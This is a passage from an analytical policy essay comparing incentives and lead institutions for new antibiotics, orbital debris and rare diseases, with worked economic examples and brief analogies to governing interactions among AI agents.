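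Suppose health systems spend €300 million a year on a heart drug that is about to lose its exclusivity. Competition from copies would cut the price by two-thirds, reducing the yearly bill to €100 million. Instead, the maker buys a voucher from the antibiotic company for €130 million and keeps competitors away for one more year. Health systems then pay an extra €200 million, of which the antibiotic company receives €130 million and the heart drug's maker keeps €70 million.

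A voucher is politically easier than a subscription because governments don't have to find €130 million in their budgets for the antibiotic. But they pay the extra €200 million through the price of the heart drug, so in this example each euro for the antibiotic company costs buyers about €1.54. The countries that use most of the heart drug pay the most, whether or not they need the antibiotic. A voucher also doesn't delink income from sales. The antibiotic company still earns more by selling more, and can stop selling if sales are poor, unless the law attaches other conditions to the voucher.

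The second European measure, a subscription, is meant to address that weakness. Member states can jointly guarantee a company either a certain income or a certain volume of purchases for several years, in return for a reliable supply. *EU pharmaceutical reform adopted*, a statement by the German Network against Antimicrobial Resistance published by the German Center for Infection Research, describes the two measures as complementary because the voucher rewards invention and the subscription keeps the drug available. It also says that their effect will depend largely on their design, funding and scope. Joining a subscription is voluntary, so member states may not take part. The network is campaigning for Germany to join.

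### How large must the payment be?

A pull payment has to be large enough to make a company willing to start work on a drug that may fail, and published estimates of the amount needed have risen over time.

| Estimate | Amount for each drug | Does the company also keep its sales income? |
|---|---|---|
| O'Neill Review, 2016 | $0.8–1.3 billion | Yes |
| Another research group, 2017 | $1–2.5 billion | No |
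| Kevin Outterson, 2021 | $2.2–4.8 billion over ten years | No |

Outterson, a law professor at Boston University, also headed CARB-X. His figure is higher than O'Neill's partly because a fully delinked payment has to replace the income from sales as well as reward the invention. The payment needed also depends on how much push funding a company has already received, since a grant reduces the cost left to cover.

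Countries could divide the payment according to their share of the world's drug market, which is how NHS England arrived at its £10 million cap. The middle of Outterson's range is $3.5 billion over ten years, or $350 million a year, so a country with 3% of the market would pay $10.5 million a year. If a country with 40% stayed out, the others would raise only $210 million a year. To make up the difference, each would have to pay two-thirds more, and the country with 3% would pay $17.5 million.

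NICE used Outterson's calculations to argue that £10 million a year was near the upper end of what England should pay. Participants in its workshops pointed out that this holds only if other countries pay their shares too. They named the United States as the most important country to persuade, and feared that European countries with little antibiotic resistance would see no reason to contribute. Each government can expect to benefit from a new antibiotic whoever pays for it, so funding the reward poses the same volunteer's dilemma as developing the drug.

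### Is the pipeline really the problem?

Since the 1990s, many researchers and companies have described resistance as the result of an "empty pipeline" of new antibiotics. The historian Claas Kirchhelle questions whether better incentives can bring back the discoveries of the mid-twentieth century. In Alas Portillo, Paterson and colleagues' *Emerging Financial Models for Antibiotic Development (2000-2016)* (2024), he attributes the decline in discoveries partly to companies that put shareholder returns ahead of reinvestment. These companies also closed many of the large laboratories that searched for natural antibiotics.

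Antibiotic sales were still growing when many of these companies left, from about $22 billion in 1998 to more than $25 billion in 2009, but cancer drugs and other treatments had become more profitable. If public payments have to match the best alternative investment, they will have to keep rising. In 2023 Novo Nordisk earned $17.8 billion from two brands of the diabetes drug semaglutide. Defenders of pull payments can reply that the reward only has to be large enough for a few companies, including small firms that specialise in antibiotics, to stay in business.

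Critics also argue that paying for new drugs takes money and attention from people who cannot get old ones. Far more people die for lack of existing antibiotics than directly from resistance, and a reserve drug in a London hospital does not help them. Companies also tend to design new antibiotics for rich countries. Many of these drugs require refrigeration and injection, which poorer clinics may not be able to provide. CARB-X requires companies to plan for access and GARDP works on it directly, but no other large research company has since licensed a new antibiotic as widely as Shionogi did.

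Some doctors put prevention and careful use ahead of new drugs from the start. In 1998 the American physician Dennis Maki compared the search for new antibiotics to "providing finer brandy to your alcoholic patients". Britain's budget gives some support to this concern, since the new subscriptions will cost up to £100 million a year, while all the government's own resistance programmes had been costing about £142 million. Part of the £100 million, however, covers drugs that hospitals would have bought anyway.

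Maki's comparison applies less well to a delinked payment, which removes the company's reason to encourage heavy use. Even with excellent prevention, resistance would keep developing, so doctors will need some new drugs. But the subscription doesn't restrain the use of older antibiotics, which make up most of what people take. It also gives companies no reason to invent a vaccine or a faster test, so governments have to fund those separately.

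Governments could also develop antibiotics more directly. China has invested public money in drug research since 2008, and by 2022 it accounted for about a fifth of the world's antibiotic development. It has 17 new antibiotics in human trials, but many of its drugs are variations on existing ones. Some researchers expect China to need subscriptions of its own to keep their makers in business.

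## Who answers for orbital debris?

No institution answers for the overall state of Earth's orbits. Each government is legally responsible for its own country's satellites, and space agencies have agreed on guidelines for clearing away old ones, but most of these guidelines are voluntary. The basic difficulty is that a company that launches a satellite slightly raises everyone else's risk of a collision and pays nothing for doing so. This is almost the reverse of the problem with antibiotics, where a government that pays for a new drug helps every other country.

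### How collisions breed debris

Space debris consists of dead satellites, used rocket stages and fragments of both. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) reports that surveillance networks track about 40,000 objects in orbit, including about 11,000 working satellites. ESA estimates that more than 1.2 million pieces of debris are larger than one centimetre, which is big enough to destroy a satellite. Most are too small to track.

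Operators have launched thousands of satellites since then. Unmanned Airspace reported a 2026 count of 4,737 satellites launched in 12 months. SpaceX's Starlink internet service alone had 11,041 working satellites, nearly two-thirds of the world's total, which implies a total of about 17,000.

In 1978 two NASA scientists, Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais, warned that collisions between satellites could create a belt of debris around the Earth. Each collision scatters fragments, and each fragment can hit something else. They estimated the number of collisions in much the same way as physicists do for molecules in a gas. In a simplified form, the expected number per year is

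N²As / (2V)

where N is the number of objects, A is the target area that one object presents to another, s is the distance an object travels in a year relative to the others, and V is the volume of space they share. Because N is squared, twice as many objects have four times as many collisions.

Suppose 5,000 objects, each with a target area of ten square metres, are spread between 600 and 1,000 km above the Earth and pass one another at 10 km per second. The formula gives about 0.15 collisions a year, or one every six or seven years. Drag from the thin upper air also slows objects until they fall and burn up. If drag removes 6% of objects a year and each collision produces 1,000 fragments, the balance between objects removed and fragments added changes as the orbits fill.

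| Objects in orbit | Collisions per year | Fragments added | Objects removed by drag | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.15 | 150 | 300 | −150 |
| 10,000 | 0.6 | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| 15,000 | 1.35 | 1,350 | 900 | +450 |

Above 10,000 objects, the total keeps growing even if nobody launches anything else. This chain reaction, now known as the Kessler syndrome, is slower in reality than in the example, which treats small fragments as full-sized objects. Altitude also matters, because drag usually clears an object from 500 km within years, but one at 900 km can stay up for centuries.

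ESA (2026) expects debris in low orbit, meaning below 2,000 km, to keep growing through collisions even without further launches. If current trends continue, it projects a long-term risk about four times its first target for sustainability. So far, explosions and other break-ups have produced more debris than collisions. There have been almost ten accidental break-ups a year over the past two decades, and break-ups in 2024 added more than 3,000 tracked fragments. Preventing explosions, for example by emptying the fuel tanks of used rockets, is therefore at least as urgent as preventing collisions.

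### Who pays after a collision

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires governments to authorise and continually supervise what their companies do in space, and makes them internationally responsible for it. This removes part of the problem of many hands, because a victim does not have to work out which engineer or subcontractor made a mistake before knowing which government to approach.

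Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a state that launches a satellite must pay for any damage the satellite causes on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, whether or not anyone was at fault. If the satellite damages another country's satellite in orbit, the launching state pays only if the damage was its fault or the fault of people for whom it is responsible. The Convention does not define fault.

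In 1978, a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite, Cosmos 954, scattered radioactive debris over Canada's northern territories. Canada used the stricter rule to claim about C$6 million, so it did not need to show that Soviet engineers had been careless. The Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million.

In February 2009 a working American communications satellite, Iridium 33, and a dead Russian one, Cosmos 2251, collided almost 800 km above Siberia, producing roughly 2,000 fragments large enough to track. Russia could argue that its satellite could not steer and that no binding rule had required anyone to remove it. Iridium could have moved its satellite, but it had no specific warning of a collision. Public forecasts predicted that the two would pass more than 500 metres apart, and other pairs looked more dangerous that day.

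Even identifying the launching states was difficult. Under the Convention, a launching state is one that launches a satellite, arranges the launch or has its territory used for it. A Russian rocket had carried Iridium 33 into orbit from Kazakhstan, so Russia and Kazakhstan were arguably launching states of the American satellite too. Neither the United States nor Russia brought a claim. Iridium could not bring one itself, because only states can claim under the Convention.

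Iridium could have recovered its losses more easily without having to prove fault, but others would still have gone uncompensated. Fragments of both satellites still appear in ESA's list of close approaches for 2025, along with fragments of a Chinese weather satellite that China destroyed in a 2007 missile test. Operators use fuel and staff time to avoid them and cannot charge anyone for this. Rao, Burgess and Kaffine (2020), in *Orbital-use fees could more than quadruple the value of the space industry*, add that small fragments are hard to trace to the satellites they came from. Liability may therefore work for a collision between two known satellites but not for most of the risk from debris.

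### From a NASA office to voluntary guidelines

NASA opened an orbital debris office in 1979, the year after Kessler and Cour-Palais published their warning. The office could study the problem and advise NASA's own missions, but other countries' debris was just as dangerous, so its experts began exchanging information with foreign agencies. In 1993 the American, European, Japanese and Russian space agencies formed the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee (IADC). Nine more agencies have joined, including China's and India's.

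| Body or rule | Started | Main role | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's debris office | 1979 | Research and standards | NASA's own missions |
| IADC | 1993 | Technical guidelines | Nobody |
| UN debris guidelines | 2007 | Political agreement on good practice | Nobody |
| US warning service (TraCSS) | Ordered in 2018 | Collision warnings | Nobody |
| US five-year disposal rule | Adopted in 2022 | Limits how long dead satellites stay in low orbit | Satellites licensed in the US or serving its market |
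| ESA's debris standard | Updated in 2023 | Stricter limits on debris | ESA's own projects |
| Zero Debris Charter | 2023 | Shared targets for 2030 | Nobody |
| EU Space Act | Proposed in 2025 | Common rules for the EU market | Nobody until it becomes law |

The IADC is a lead institution without legal power. Its 2002 guidelines ask operators to prevent explosions, avoid collisions and remove objects from low orbit within 25 years of a mission's end. National laws and technical standards have since drawn on them. In 2007 the UN General Assembly endorsed a similar set of guidelines, which are also voluntary and set no deadline for removal. Agreement among so many governments widened the guidelines' political support but made them less precise.

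ESA tightened its own standard in 2023. Its spacecraft must now leave low orbit within five years, and the chance that a dead one collides with anything larger than a centimetre before it falls must be below 1 in 1,000. That year ESA also launched the Zero Debris Charter, whose signatories aim to clear at least 99% of their objects by 2030. Twelve countries signed it in May 2024, and others have joined since. The charter is a public promise by companies and governments, but it has no penalty for those that fail to keep it.

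ESA's compliance figures show what two decades of mostly voluntary rules have achieved. The table leaves out objects already low enough to fall in time without any action. The ranges are wide because compliance varied greatly, and generally rose, over the decade or so they cover.

| Objects that needed to be moved | Operators tried | Operators succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites in low orbit, 25-year limit | 20–85% | 5–85% |
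| Satellites in low orbit, 5-year limit | – | 5–65% |
| Rocket stages in low orbit, 25-year limit | 50–95% | 45–90% |
| Rocket stages in low orbit, 5-year limit | – | 30–80% |
| Satellites near geostationary orbit | 85–100% | 70–90% |

Operators now steer more than 65% of rocket stages to a controlled re-entry after launch, up from 10% a decade ago. It is hard to say how much of this improvement the guidelines caused. ESA links part of the increase to large constellations such as Starlink, which mostly fly so low that almost 90% of their satellites would meet the 25-year limit without any effort. Companies have their own reasons to fly low, including faster connections, and a company with thousands of satellites has reason to limit debris because it could hit the company's other satellites.

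Compliance is also high in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up, where a satellite stays above the same point on the equator. Positions there are scarce and valuable, and an operator that leaves a dead satellite behind endangers its own replacement satellite. Compliance is lower among heavy satellites in low orbit. Of those over 1,000 kg that have finished their missions since 2020, only 57% will come down within 25 years, compared with 86% to 99% of lighter ones. Voluntary rules seem to have worked best where compliance took little effort or benefited the operator. ESA considers current compliance too low to keep orbits usable in the long run, and thinks even the common 90% target will have to rise to nearly 100%.

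### The American five-year rule

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), whose main job is regulating radio, was the first regulator to impose a five-year limit on companies. It licenses satellites to use radio frequencies, so it can refuse a licence to a company without an acceptable disposal plan. In 2022 it cut the limit for low orbit from 25 years to five for satellites launched from late September 2024. Leaders of the House science committee had asked the FCC to hold off, partly because they doubted that it had the authority, but no other agency had both a clearer mandate and the power to refuse permission.

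Suppose operators launch 100 satellites a year and each works for five years. If each then takes 25 years to fall, there will eventually be 3,000 in orbit, of which 2,500 are dead. With a five-year limit there will be 1,000, of which 500 are dead. In both cases, 500 satellites are working.

The FCC issued its first debris fine in October 2023, when the television company Dish agreed to pay $150,000. Dish had promised to move its satellite EchoStar-7 about 300 km above geostationary orbit at the end of its life, but the satellite ran low on fuel and reached only about 122 km. The fine was for breaking that promise, not for violating the five-year rule. It showed that the FCC was willing to punish a company, but the amount was small for a business that can earn millions of dollars from a few more months of service.

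Evidence on the five-year rule will take longer, because a satellite launched in 2025 that works for five years does not have to come down until 2035. ESA's figures for a five-year limit show how older satellites would have done under such a limit and do not measure the effect of the American rule.

### Who sends the warnings

For years, the US military supplied most of the warnings that told operators of steerable satellites when to move. In 2018 President Trump directed the Commerce Department to take over this work for civil satellites. Its Office of Space Commerce began building the Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS), the closest equivalent for satellites to the shared monitoring service that ten developers might set up for their agents. TraCSS has a mandate and good information, but its funding has been uncertain since 2025.

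The second Trump administration's 2026 budget proposal would have cut the office's funding from $65 million to $10 million and ended TraCSS (Payload, *NOAA Proposes Terminating TraCSS Program*). Industry groups wrote to Congress to defend it, according to Breaking Defense (2025), and Congress provided $52.5 million. The administration then requested only $11 million for 2027. SpaceNews' *Commerce Department budget proposal would halt work on TraCSS* reports that the plan would cut 16 posts and preserve the test version while officials worked out a new way to run and fund the system.

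The dispute has not stopped satellite operators from joining TraCSS. It had 17 pilot users in February 2026, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *OSC Opens TraCSS “Waitlist” for Satellite Operators* (2026). By the time of a House hearing later that year, it had 62 users with more than 11,000 satellites, as FedScoop's *Space commerce official says TraCSS work continues despite budget uncertainty* reports. Many of those satellites must be Starlink's, since all other operators together have only about 6,000 working satellites. In August the system had more than 70 users but was still officially a pilot because of its uncertain budget, according to Jewett's *TraCSS Traffic Coordination System Remains in Pilot Mode Due to Budget 'Uncertainty'* (2026). One person in the industry told FedScoop that it was already effectively operational.

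The office may start charging users. An executive order in December 2025 removed the requirement that basic safety information be free. The office's director, Taylor Jordan, has said fees are one option and operators might contribute data instead. The warnings are a club good, so the office can charge for them, but an operator without them endangers other operators' satellites as well as its own. Richard DalBello, who used to run the office, warns in SpaceNexus' *TraCSS User Fees* that charging for basic data could weaken shared safety norms. His objection is strongest for small operators, which are the most likely to drop out.

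SpaceX has begun to supply warnings itself. In August 2026 it expanded Stargaze, a free safety service for other commercial operators, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Expands ‘Stargaze’ Free Space Safety Service for Commercial Satellite Operators* (2026). It has also agreed to give the US military Stargaze's observations in return for access to a military catalogue of orbits, as EconoTimes' *SpaceX Data Deal Links Stargaze to U.S. Space Tracking Catalog* (2026) reports. SpaceX has nearly two-thirds of all working satellites, so it gains enough from safer orbits to pay for monitoring by itself. This makes satellite operators a privileged group in Olson's sense. The other operators get a free service, but they depend on a competitor that has no duty to keep providing it. Companies that sell tracking data also worry about losing customers to Stargaze.

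### Why free access fills an orbit

Warnings help operators to avoid collisions but do not affect how many satellites they launch. Suppose each satellite earns v a year and costs c, and that N satellites share an orbit. A collision costs its owner L, and k is the yearly chance that any one of the other satellites will cause one. When N is large, each satellite's expected profit is

v − c − kNL

Companies keep launching as long as this is above zero, so free entry stops at

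N = (v − c) / (kL)

The total value of all the satellites is N(v − c − kNL), which is highest at

N = (v − c) / (2kL)

When N satellites are already in orbit, one more faces an expected loss of kNL and adds kL to the expected loss of each of the others, which comes to another kNL. Its owner considers only the loss to its own satellite, so free entry leads to exactly twice as many satellites as would be best for the industry as a whole.

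Suppose v is $3 million, c is $1 million, L is $20 million and k is 1 in 100,000. These values make collisions far more common than they are today.

| Satellites | Expected damage to each | Profit of each | Total value per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | $0.5 million | $1.5 million | $3.75 billion |
| 5,000 | $1 million | $1 million | $5 billion |
| 7,500 | $1.5 million | $0.5 million | $3.75 billion |
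| 10,000 | $2 million | $0 | $0 |

With free entry, operators keep launching until there are 10,000 satellites, when collisions have used up the orbit's whole value. A yearly fee can hold the number at the best level, 5,000, if it equals the harm each satellite does to the others at that level, which is kNL, or $1 million. Each satellite then earns $3 million a year, and its operator pays $1 million in costs and $1 million in fees and expects to lose $1 million to damage, so nobody launches another. The orbit's value, $5 billion a year, goes to whoever collects the fee. Operators make no profit with or without the fee, so they have little reason to support it unless they get some of the money back.

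A company that owns two-thirds of the satellites bears about two-thirds of the damage that its next launch does to existing satellites, and should take that part into account without a fee. In this simple model, it should therefore pay only a third of the full fee. Rao and colleagues warn, however, that a large operator might also deliberately put its rivals at risk.

### What a fee might be worth

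Rao and colleagues replaced the simple formula with a model that follows satellites and debris in low orbit over time. They fitted it to data on satellites, debris and collision risk up to 2017 and on the industry's revenues and costs from 2005 to 2015. They then compared two futures. In one, companies launched whenever they expected to profit. In the other, they also paid a yearly fee for each satellite equal to the damage it would cause others, now and later.

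The best fee was about $14,900 per satellite in 2020 and rose by about 14% a year to $235,000 in 2040. By comparison, the average satellite made a profit of about $2.1 million in 2015. The fee raised the long-run value of the industry from about $600 billion to about $3 trillion. When the researchers varied the model's settings to allow for uncertainty in the data, the value rose by a factor of 4.2 to 6.5 in 95% of cases. Delaying the fee until 2025 lost about $300 billion of value by 2040, and delaying it until 2035 lost about $700 billion.

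The fee is based on time in orbit because a satellite endangers others for as long as it stays there. It also gives owners a reason to bring down old satellites that no longer earn much. A launch charge would instead encourage owners to leave existing satellites in orbit, because it keeps out newcomers and gives owners no reason to remove what is already there.

As Rao and colleagues say, their results are best read as orders of magnitude. They assumed that debris never hits other debris, which excludes the Kessler syndrome from the model and probably makes the benefit of a fee look too small. They also assumed that every operator follows the 25-year guideline. On the other hand, the model describes an industry of separate satellites and uses no data from large constellations. Operators launched 466 satellites in 2017, about a tenth of the recent yearly number, and many of the new ones are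 small and cheap. The reason for charging a fee still holds, but the exact amount is out of date.

Later economic research filled some of these gaps. Akhil Rao and Giacomo Rondina modeled collisions between pieces of debris and showed that free entry can lead to runaway debris growth. In 2023 Julien Guyot, Rao and Sébastien Rouillon studied competition among a few large constellations and found that it also reduces the value people get from orbit. Large operators may care more about collisions than small ones do, but that does not make a fee or a rule unnecessary.

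Even a low fee could pay for warnings. The Office of Space Commerce's entire 2026 budget is roughly $3,100 for each of about 17,000 working satellites, or about a fifth of the fee that Rao and colleagues calculated for 2020. Charging operators for having satellites in orbit, rather than for using TraCSS, would not tempt them to give up their warnings.

### Deposits, disposal rules and paid removal

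A refundable deposit is simpler to run than a yearly fee. Suppose bringing down an old satellite uses fuel that could have earned its owner another $300,000. Even if the owner were certain to be fined $150,000, the amount Dish paid, it would still make more money by leaving the satellite up. A deposit of $500,000, returned only after the satellite comes down, would make bringing it down the better choice. The authority already holds the money, so the deposit also works if the company goes bankrupt. But an owner who expects to get the whole deposit back pays almost nothing for the risk the satellite creates while it is working. Governments may also prefer a fee, because a refundable deposit does not necessarily raise any money.

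One advantage of a disposal rule is that regulators already know how to write it into a licence. However, it gives every satellite the same five years, which is too long for some and needlessly short for others. Neither disposal rules nor deposits limit the number of launches. If dead satellites leave orbit sooner, orbits become safer and companies launch more, until the risk has risen again.

Rules for new satellites do not remove existing debris. In its 2025 report, quoted by ScienceAlert, ESA concluded that "the space debris environment has to be actively cleaned up". Removal is a public good with few private customers, so governments have started to pay for it. In 2020 ESA agreed to pay the Swiss company ClearSpace €86 million to bring down part of an old European rocket. Other debris appears to have hit that part in 2023, before the mission could fly, and ESA later chose one of its own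 satellites as the new target. In 2024 a spacecraft built by the company Astroscale for Japan's space agency flew to within about 15 metres of an old Japanese rocket stage to prepare for a later mission to remove it. Britain opened a £75.6 million competition in 2025 to remove two dead British satellites.

Removing 50 large objects at the British price of about £38 million each would cost about £1.9 billion. The price should fall with practice, and a promise to buy many removals would give companies a reason to invest, as purchase commitments do for new drugs. NASA economists concluded in 2023 that some cheaper methods, such as nudging large objects out of each other's way, could repay their costs within a decade.

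Ownership is another obstacle. A dead satellite remains under the jurisdiction of the state that registered it, and nobody else may remove it without permission, so all three buyers chose objects from their own country or agency. Many of the most dangerous objects are old Soviet rocket stages, which Western governments cannot simply pay to remove.

Removing debris also encourages launches. In the worked example, suppose a clean-up halves k, the chance of a collision. With free entry, operators then keep launching until there are 20,000 satellites instead of 10,000. Each satellite faces the same expected damage of $2 million, and the total value is still zero. If operators also pay the $1 million fee, the orbit holds 10,000 satellites and is worth $10 billion a year, twice its value with the fee alone.

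Rao and colleagues found a similar effect in their larger model. Even when removal cost nothing and cleared half of all debris every year, it recovered at most 9.5% of the value lost through free entry. In the worst case it increased the loss by about 3%. Removal could still be useful, since the model left out the chain reaction that removal is meant to prevent. But governments that pay for removal without limiting new debris may mostly be subsidising further launches.

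### If only one country charges

If only one country charged a fee, its operators would have a reason to leave. Suppose it charges $1 million per satellite, while a company can operate from another country for an extra $100,000 a year. Companies will move, and with free entry the number of satellites will level off at 9,500 instead of 10,000. The country will lose its satellite industry while making the orbit hardly any safer.

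To prevent this, every country would have to charge the same fee for the same collision risk, according to CIRES, the University of Colorado institute where Burgess worked. Each country could keep the revenue from its own operators, so they would not need a world tax office. Rao and colleagues point to a group of Pacific island states that charge tuna fleets a common minimum price, and to the EU's market in carbon permits. In both cases the members already belonged to an organisation that could run the scheme. The countries that launch satellites include rivals such as the United States, China and Russia, which share no such organisation.

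A government can also apply its rules to any company that wants to sell to its customers. The FCC's five-year limit covers foreign satellites that serve the American market, so a company cannot escape it by moving its headquarters. This gives governments with large markets considerable power over companies that sell internet access or satellite images, but none over foreign companies that sell only at home or over other countries' armed forces. In 2018 more than a fifth of working satellites had acknowledged military users.

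The EU Space Act would use market access in the same way. The European Commission's June 2025 proposal would set common rules on safety, security and debris, and let non-EU companies sell in the EU if their own countries' rules were comparable. The law firm Heuking (2026) describes strong support for the aims but criticism of the Act's scope, its treatment of foreign companies and the division of work between the EU and its member states. In May 2026 every member state still had a formal reservation about the text, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *EU Space Act Update (May 2026)*. Governments also worried about satellites with both civil and military uses.

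On November 19, 2026, the European Parliament's industry committee backed the Act by 72 votes to one, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back EU ‘Space Act’ as orbital congestion doubles in three years* (2026). The committee wants any recognition of foreign rules to last four years, with the option of one more, and to depend on European companies getting access in return. But the member states must also approve the Act, and their governments had rejected a third rewrite by December 8, SatNews' *EU Governments Reject Third Rewrite of Proposed EU Space Act* (2026) reports.

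## Why did owners appear in these cases, and what carries over to AI?

Experts warned about rare diseases, antimicrobial resistance and orbital debris for 15 to 70 years before an institution took the lead on each. In all three cases, that leadership grew out of existing organisations with staff and some authority. Two accounts of how neglected problems gain attention and money, one from political science and one from global health, help explain the delay.

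### Problems, solutions and politics

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon proposed that politics has three separate streams. The problem stream contains conditions that people have come to see as the government's business. The policy stream contains solutions that experts have worked out, and the politics stream contains elections, lobbying and changes in the public mood. Governments act during a "policy window", a short period when the three come together. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) explains that a window may be opened by a crisis or by a policy entrepreneur, a person who works persistently to attach a solution to a problem that politicians want to solve.

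The Orphan Drug Act fits this account well. The FDA studied unprofitable drugs in 1975 but recommended almost nothing, so the problem had no solution. By 1983, Abbey Meyers and other relatives of patients had made the problem well known, Henry Waxman's bill offered a solution, and the large drug companies had dropped their opposition.

Space debris is a less clear case. *The Sky is Falling* (Wilson, 2022), a thesis completed in 2016, compared several explanations from political science and found that Kingdon's best accounted for the growth of debris policy. Wilson expected governments to go on limiting new debris rather than remove much of the old, and so far they have. But the 2009 collision between an American and a Russian satellite did not quickly produce a binding rule, and the United States adopted its five-year limit 13 years later. Signé cites research by Thomas Birkland that may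 explain the delay. According to that research, a shocking event is more likely to change policy if its cause is clear and organised groups are ready to use it. After the collision it was unclear who was at fault, and there seems to have been no organised group of victims.

Kingdon mainly explained how a problem gets onto the agenda, rather than how it gets funded. Later researchers separated the two steps. One of them, whom Signé calls Øvald, argues that the first step produces only a commitment, and that different people then have to bargain over the policy itself. The UN's 2024 declaration on antimicrobial resistance stopped at the first step, because governments promised funded national plans but obliged no one to provide the funds.

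Kingdon's three streams are easy to find after the event. If Congress had rejected Waxman's bill, a follower of Kingdon could have said that the politics were not ready. Researchers have cited Kingdon's book more than 30,000 times, but DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, report criticism that these researchers use the same terms with different meanings. Kingdon's account is therefore more useful for showing campaigners what to prepare than for predicting which problems will get an owner.

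### Why severity is not enough

*Generation of political priority for global health initiatives* (Shiffman and Smith, 2007) lists 11 factors that help a health problem win political support. They fall into four groups: the strength of the people and organisations involved, the ideas they use to describe the problem, the political context, and features of the problem itself. Each factor helps, other things being equal, but none is necessary or sufficient. For example, polio eradication gets substantial money although polio now harms few people, while pneumonia gets little although it kills many.

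The three cases also suggest that severity alone explains little about how much power a problem's leaders have. Resistant bacteria directly cause more than a million deaths a year, yet the leaders on resistance have less power over its causes than the FDA has over which orphan drugs reach the market. Other features of the problem mattered more. Congress could define a rare disease by counting patients and reward companies through tax relief and exclusivity, without a large new spending programme. To control resistance, governments have to pay for laboratories and clean water, and change what doctors and farmers do.

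The people involved also differed. A determined leader and a coalition of patients pushed for action on rare diseases, while experts led the work on resistance and debris. The patients also had an easier political task because they needed to persuade only one legislature, whereas campaigners on resistance deal with four international organisations and nearly 200 governments.

How people define a problem affects which institution takes charge of it. *Planetary Antimicrobial Resistance Regimes and Collective Action* (Weldon, 2023) traces the governance of resistance from 1945, when each sector worked separately. From about 1980, some experts argued that the health of people, animals and the environment had to be managed together, and this view spread widely between 2000 and 2015. It gave the farming and animal health organisations a reason to share the lead with WHO. Similarly, officials who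 see harm between AI agents as a product fault will probably send it to a consumer safety agency, while those who see it as market manipulation will send it to a competition authority.

### Attention to resistance and to climate change

*The drivers of global attention in complex and creeping crises* (Zaman, 2022) compares resistance with climate change, because both get worse slowly, cross borders and arise from actions that benefit the people who take them. Climate change gets far more attention. Zaman's literature search found 1,960 publications on framing and climate change, but 41 on framing and resistance.

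Zaman concludes that lasting global attention requires a scientific basis, people who organise and protest (mobilisation), interest beyond specialists (popularisation) and people taking sides (polarisation). Resistance has good science but almost no protests, little public interest and no opposing camps. The politicians who deal with it are mostly health ministers. Its experts avoid polarisation because they think it would hinder an effective response.

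Zaman argues that the vagueness of climate science in the 1950s helped, because the debate drew in more experts and let other groups interpret the problem in their own way. Many environmental and anti-nuclear groups were also losing their original causes and took up climate change instead. Campaigners against resistance had no similar groups to draw on.

This comparison explains the difference in attention better than it explains who takes charge. Zaman developed the four conditions while studying the same two problems, so they need testing on others. The Orphan Drug Act passed after the main opponents had changed sides, and space agencies formed a committee on debris when the public had hardly any interest in it. Climate change has received decades of attention without an adequate response, as Zaman acknowledges. Public attention probably matters most when a legislature has to provide money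 or force people to change. Organisations that already have budgets can start exchanging information without public attention.

### The cases side by side

The table separates new antibiotics from the overuse of existing ones because the two need different incentives. None of the leads has all five parts of ownership.

| | Rare diseases | Overuse of antimicrobials | New antibiotics | Orbital debris |
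|---|---|---|---|---|
| From first warning to first lead | 20 years (1963–1983) | 70 years (1945–2015) | About 20 years (1990s–2016) | 15 years (1978–1993) |
| Who pressed for it | Patients' families | Experts and the British government | Researchers, companies and the O'Neill Review | Space agency scientists |
| Lead institution | FDA | Four international organisations | No single lead; funders such as CARB-X and GARDP, and some health services | Committee of space agencies (IADC) |
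| Product or change of conduct | Product | Conduct | Product to hold in reserve | Conduct |
| Main incentive | Exclusivity and tax credits | National plans and targets | Grants, then fixed yearly fees | Voluntary guidelines, then licence conditions |
| Result | Many new drugs, but most rare diseases still have no treatment | 173 countries with plans, few of them fully funded | Two existing drugs under contract in England; effect on new drugs unknown | Better disposal, but debris still growing |

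The delays depend on where one starts counting. The 1963 warning about "pharmaceutical orphans" concerned drugs for children, and counting from the FDA's 1975 study would reduce the delay for rare diseases to eight years. NASA opened a debris office only a year after its scientists' warning, but that office could not represent other countries.

The space agencies acted quickly partly because there were few of them, their own spacecraft were in danger, and their committee needed no new law. But the committee cannot enforce anything. Patients' families had to campaign for a law, and they got an office that could offer companies something valuable. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but a lead organization that forms easily may be weak because its members have given up so little.

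### Matching the incentive to the problem

The right incentive depends on whether other people benefit when a company sells or launches more. Suppose a company's income is

a + bq

where q is the quantity it sells or launches, a is what it receives whatever the quantity, and b is what it gains from one more unit. Ideally, b should reflect what one more unit is worth to everybody, including people who neither buy nor sell it.

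Exclusivity raises b, which suits a treatment for a rare disease because each additional patient benefits from it. One more course of a reserve antibiotic may help a patient, but it also makes the drug less effective for others, so a fixed fee for the antibiotic raises a and keeps b close to zero. A yearly fee on satellites lowers b by the damage that one more satellite does to the others. A rule that forbids the most harmful launches can have a similar effect.

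The evidence is stronger for the match between exclusivity and a sellable product than for the other two matches. The Orphan Drug Act led to more trials, although some of the reward went to drugs for artificially split diseases and to drugs that might have sold well anyway.

England paid fixed fees for antibiotics that companies had already developed, so its scheme is not yet evidence that such fees lead companies to develop new ones. The EU has chosen to reward antibiotics partly with transferable exclusivity vouchers, which are politically easier than fixed fees.

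Fees for orbital debris have not been tried. *The Wicked Problem of Space Debris* (2026) argues that nobody has the information to set the right fee, since the harm varies with the orbit, the type of satellite and the debris already there. Poorer countries might also see a fee as a way for rich ones to keep them out of space. A market in permits to create debris would let companies find the cheapest way to stay under a limit, but no world authority exists to set the limit or check compliance. Even without the information to set the best fee, a rough one could reduce the harm if enough countries charged it.

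A rule can work without a world authority if companies need something that the regulator controls. In December 2017 the American regulator, the FCC, refused permission to the start-up Swarm Technologies because its satellites were too small to track reliably. Swarm launched them a month later on an Indian rocket, but it still needed American radio frequencies to communicate with them. It exchanged signals with the satellites from ground stations in the US state of Georgia, which gave the FCC authority over the company, and Swarm paid a penalty of $900,000.

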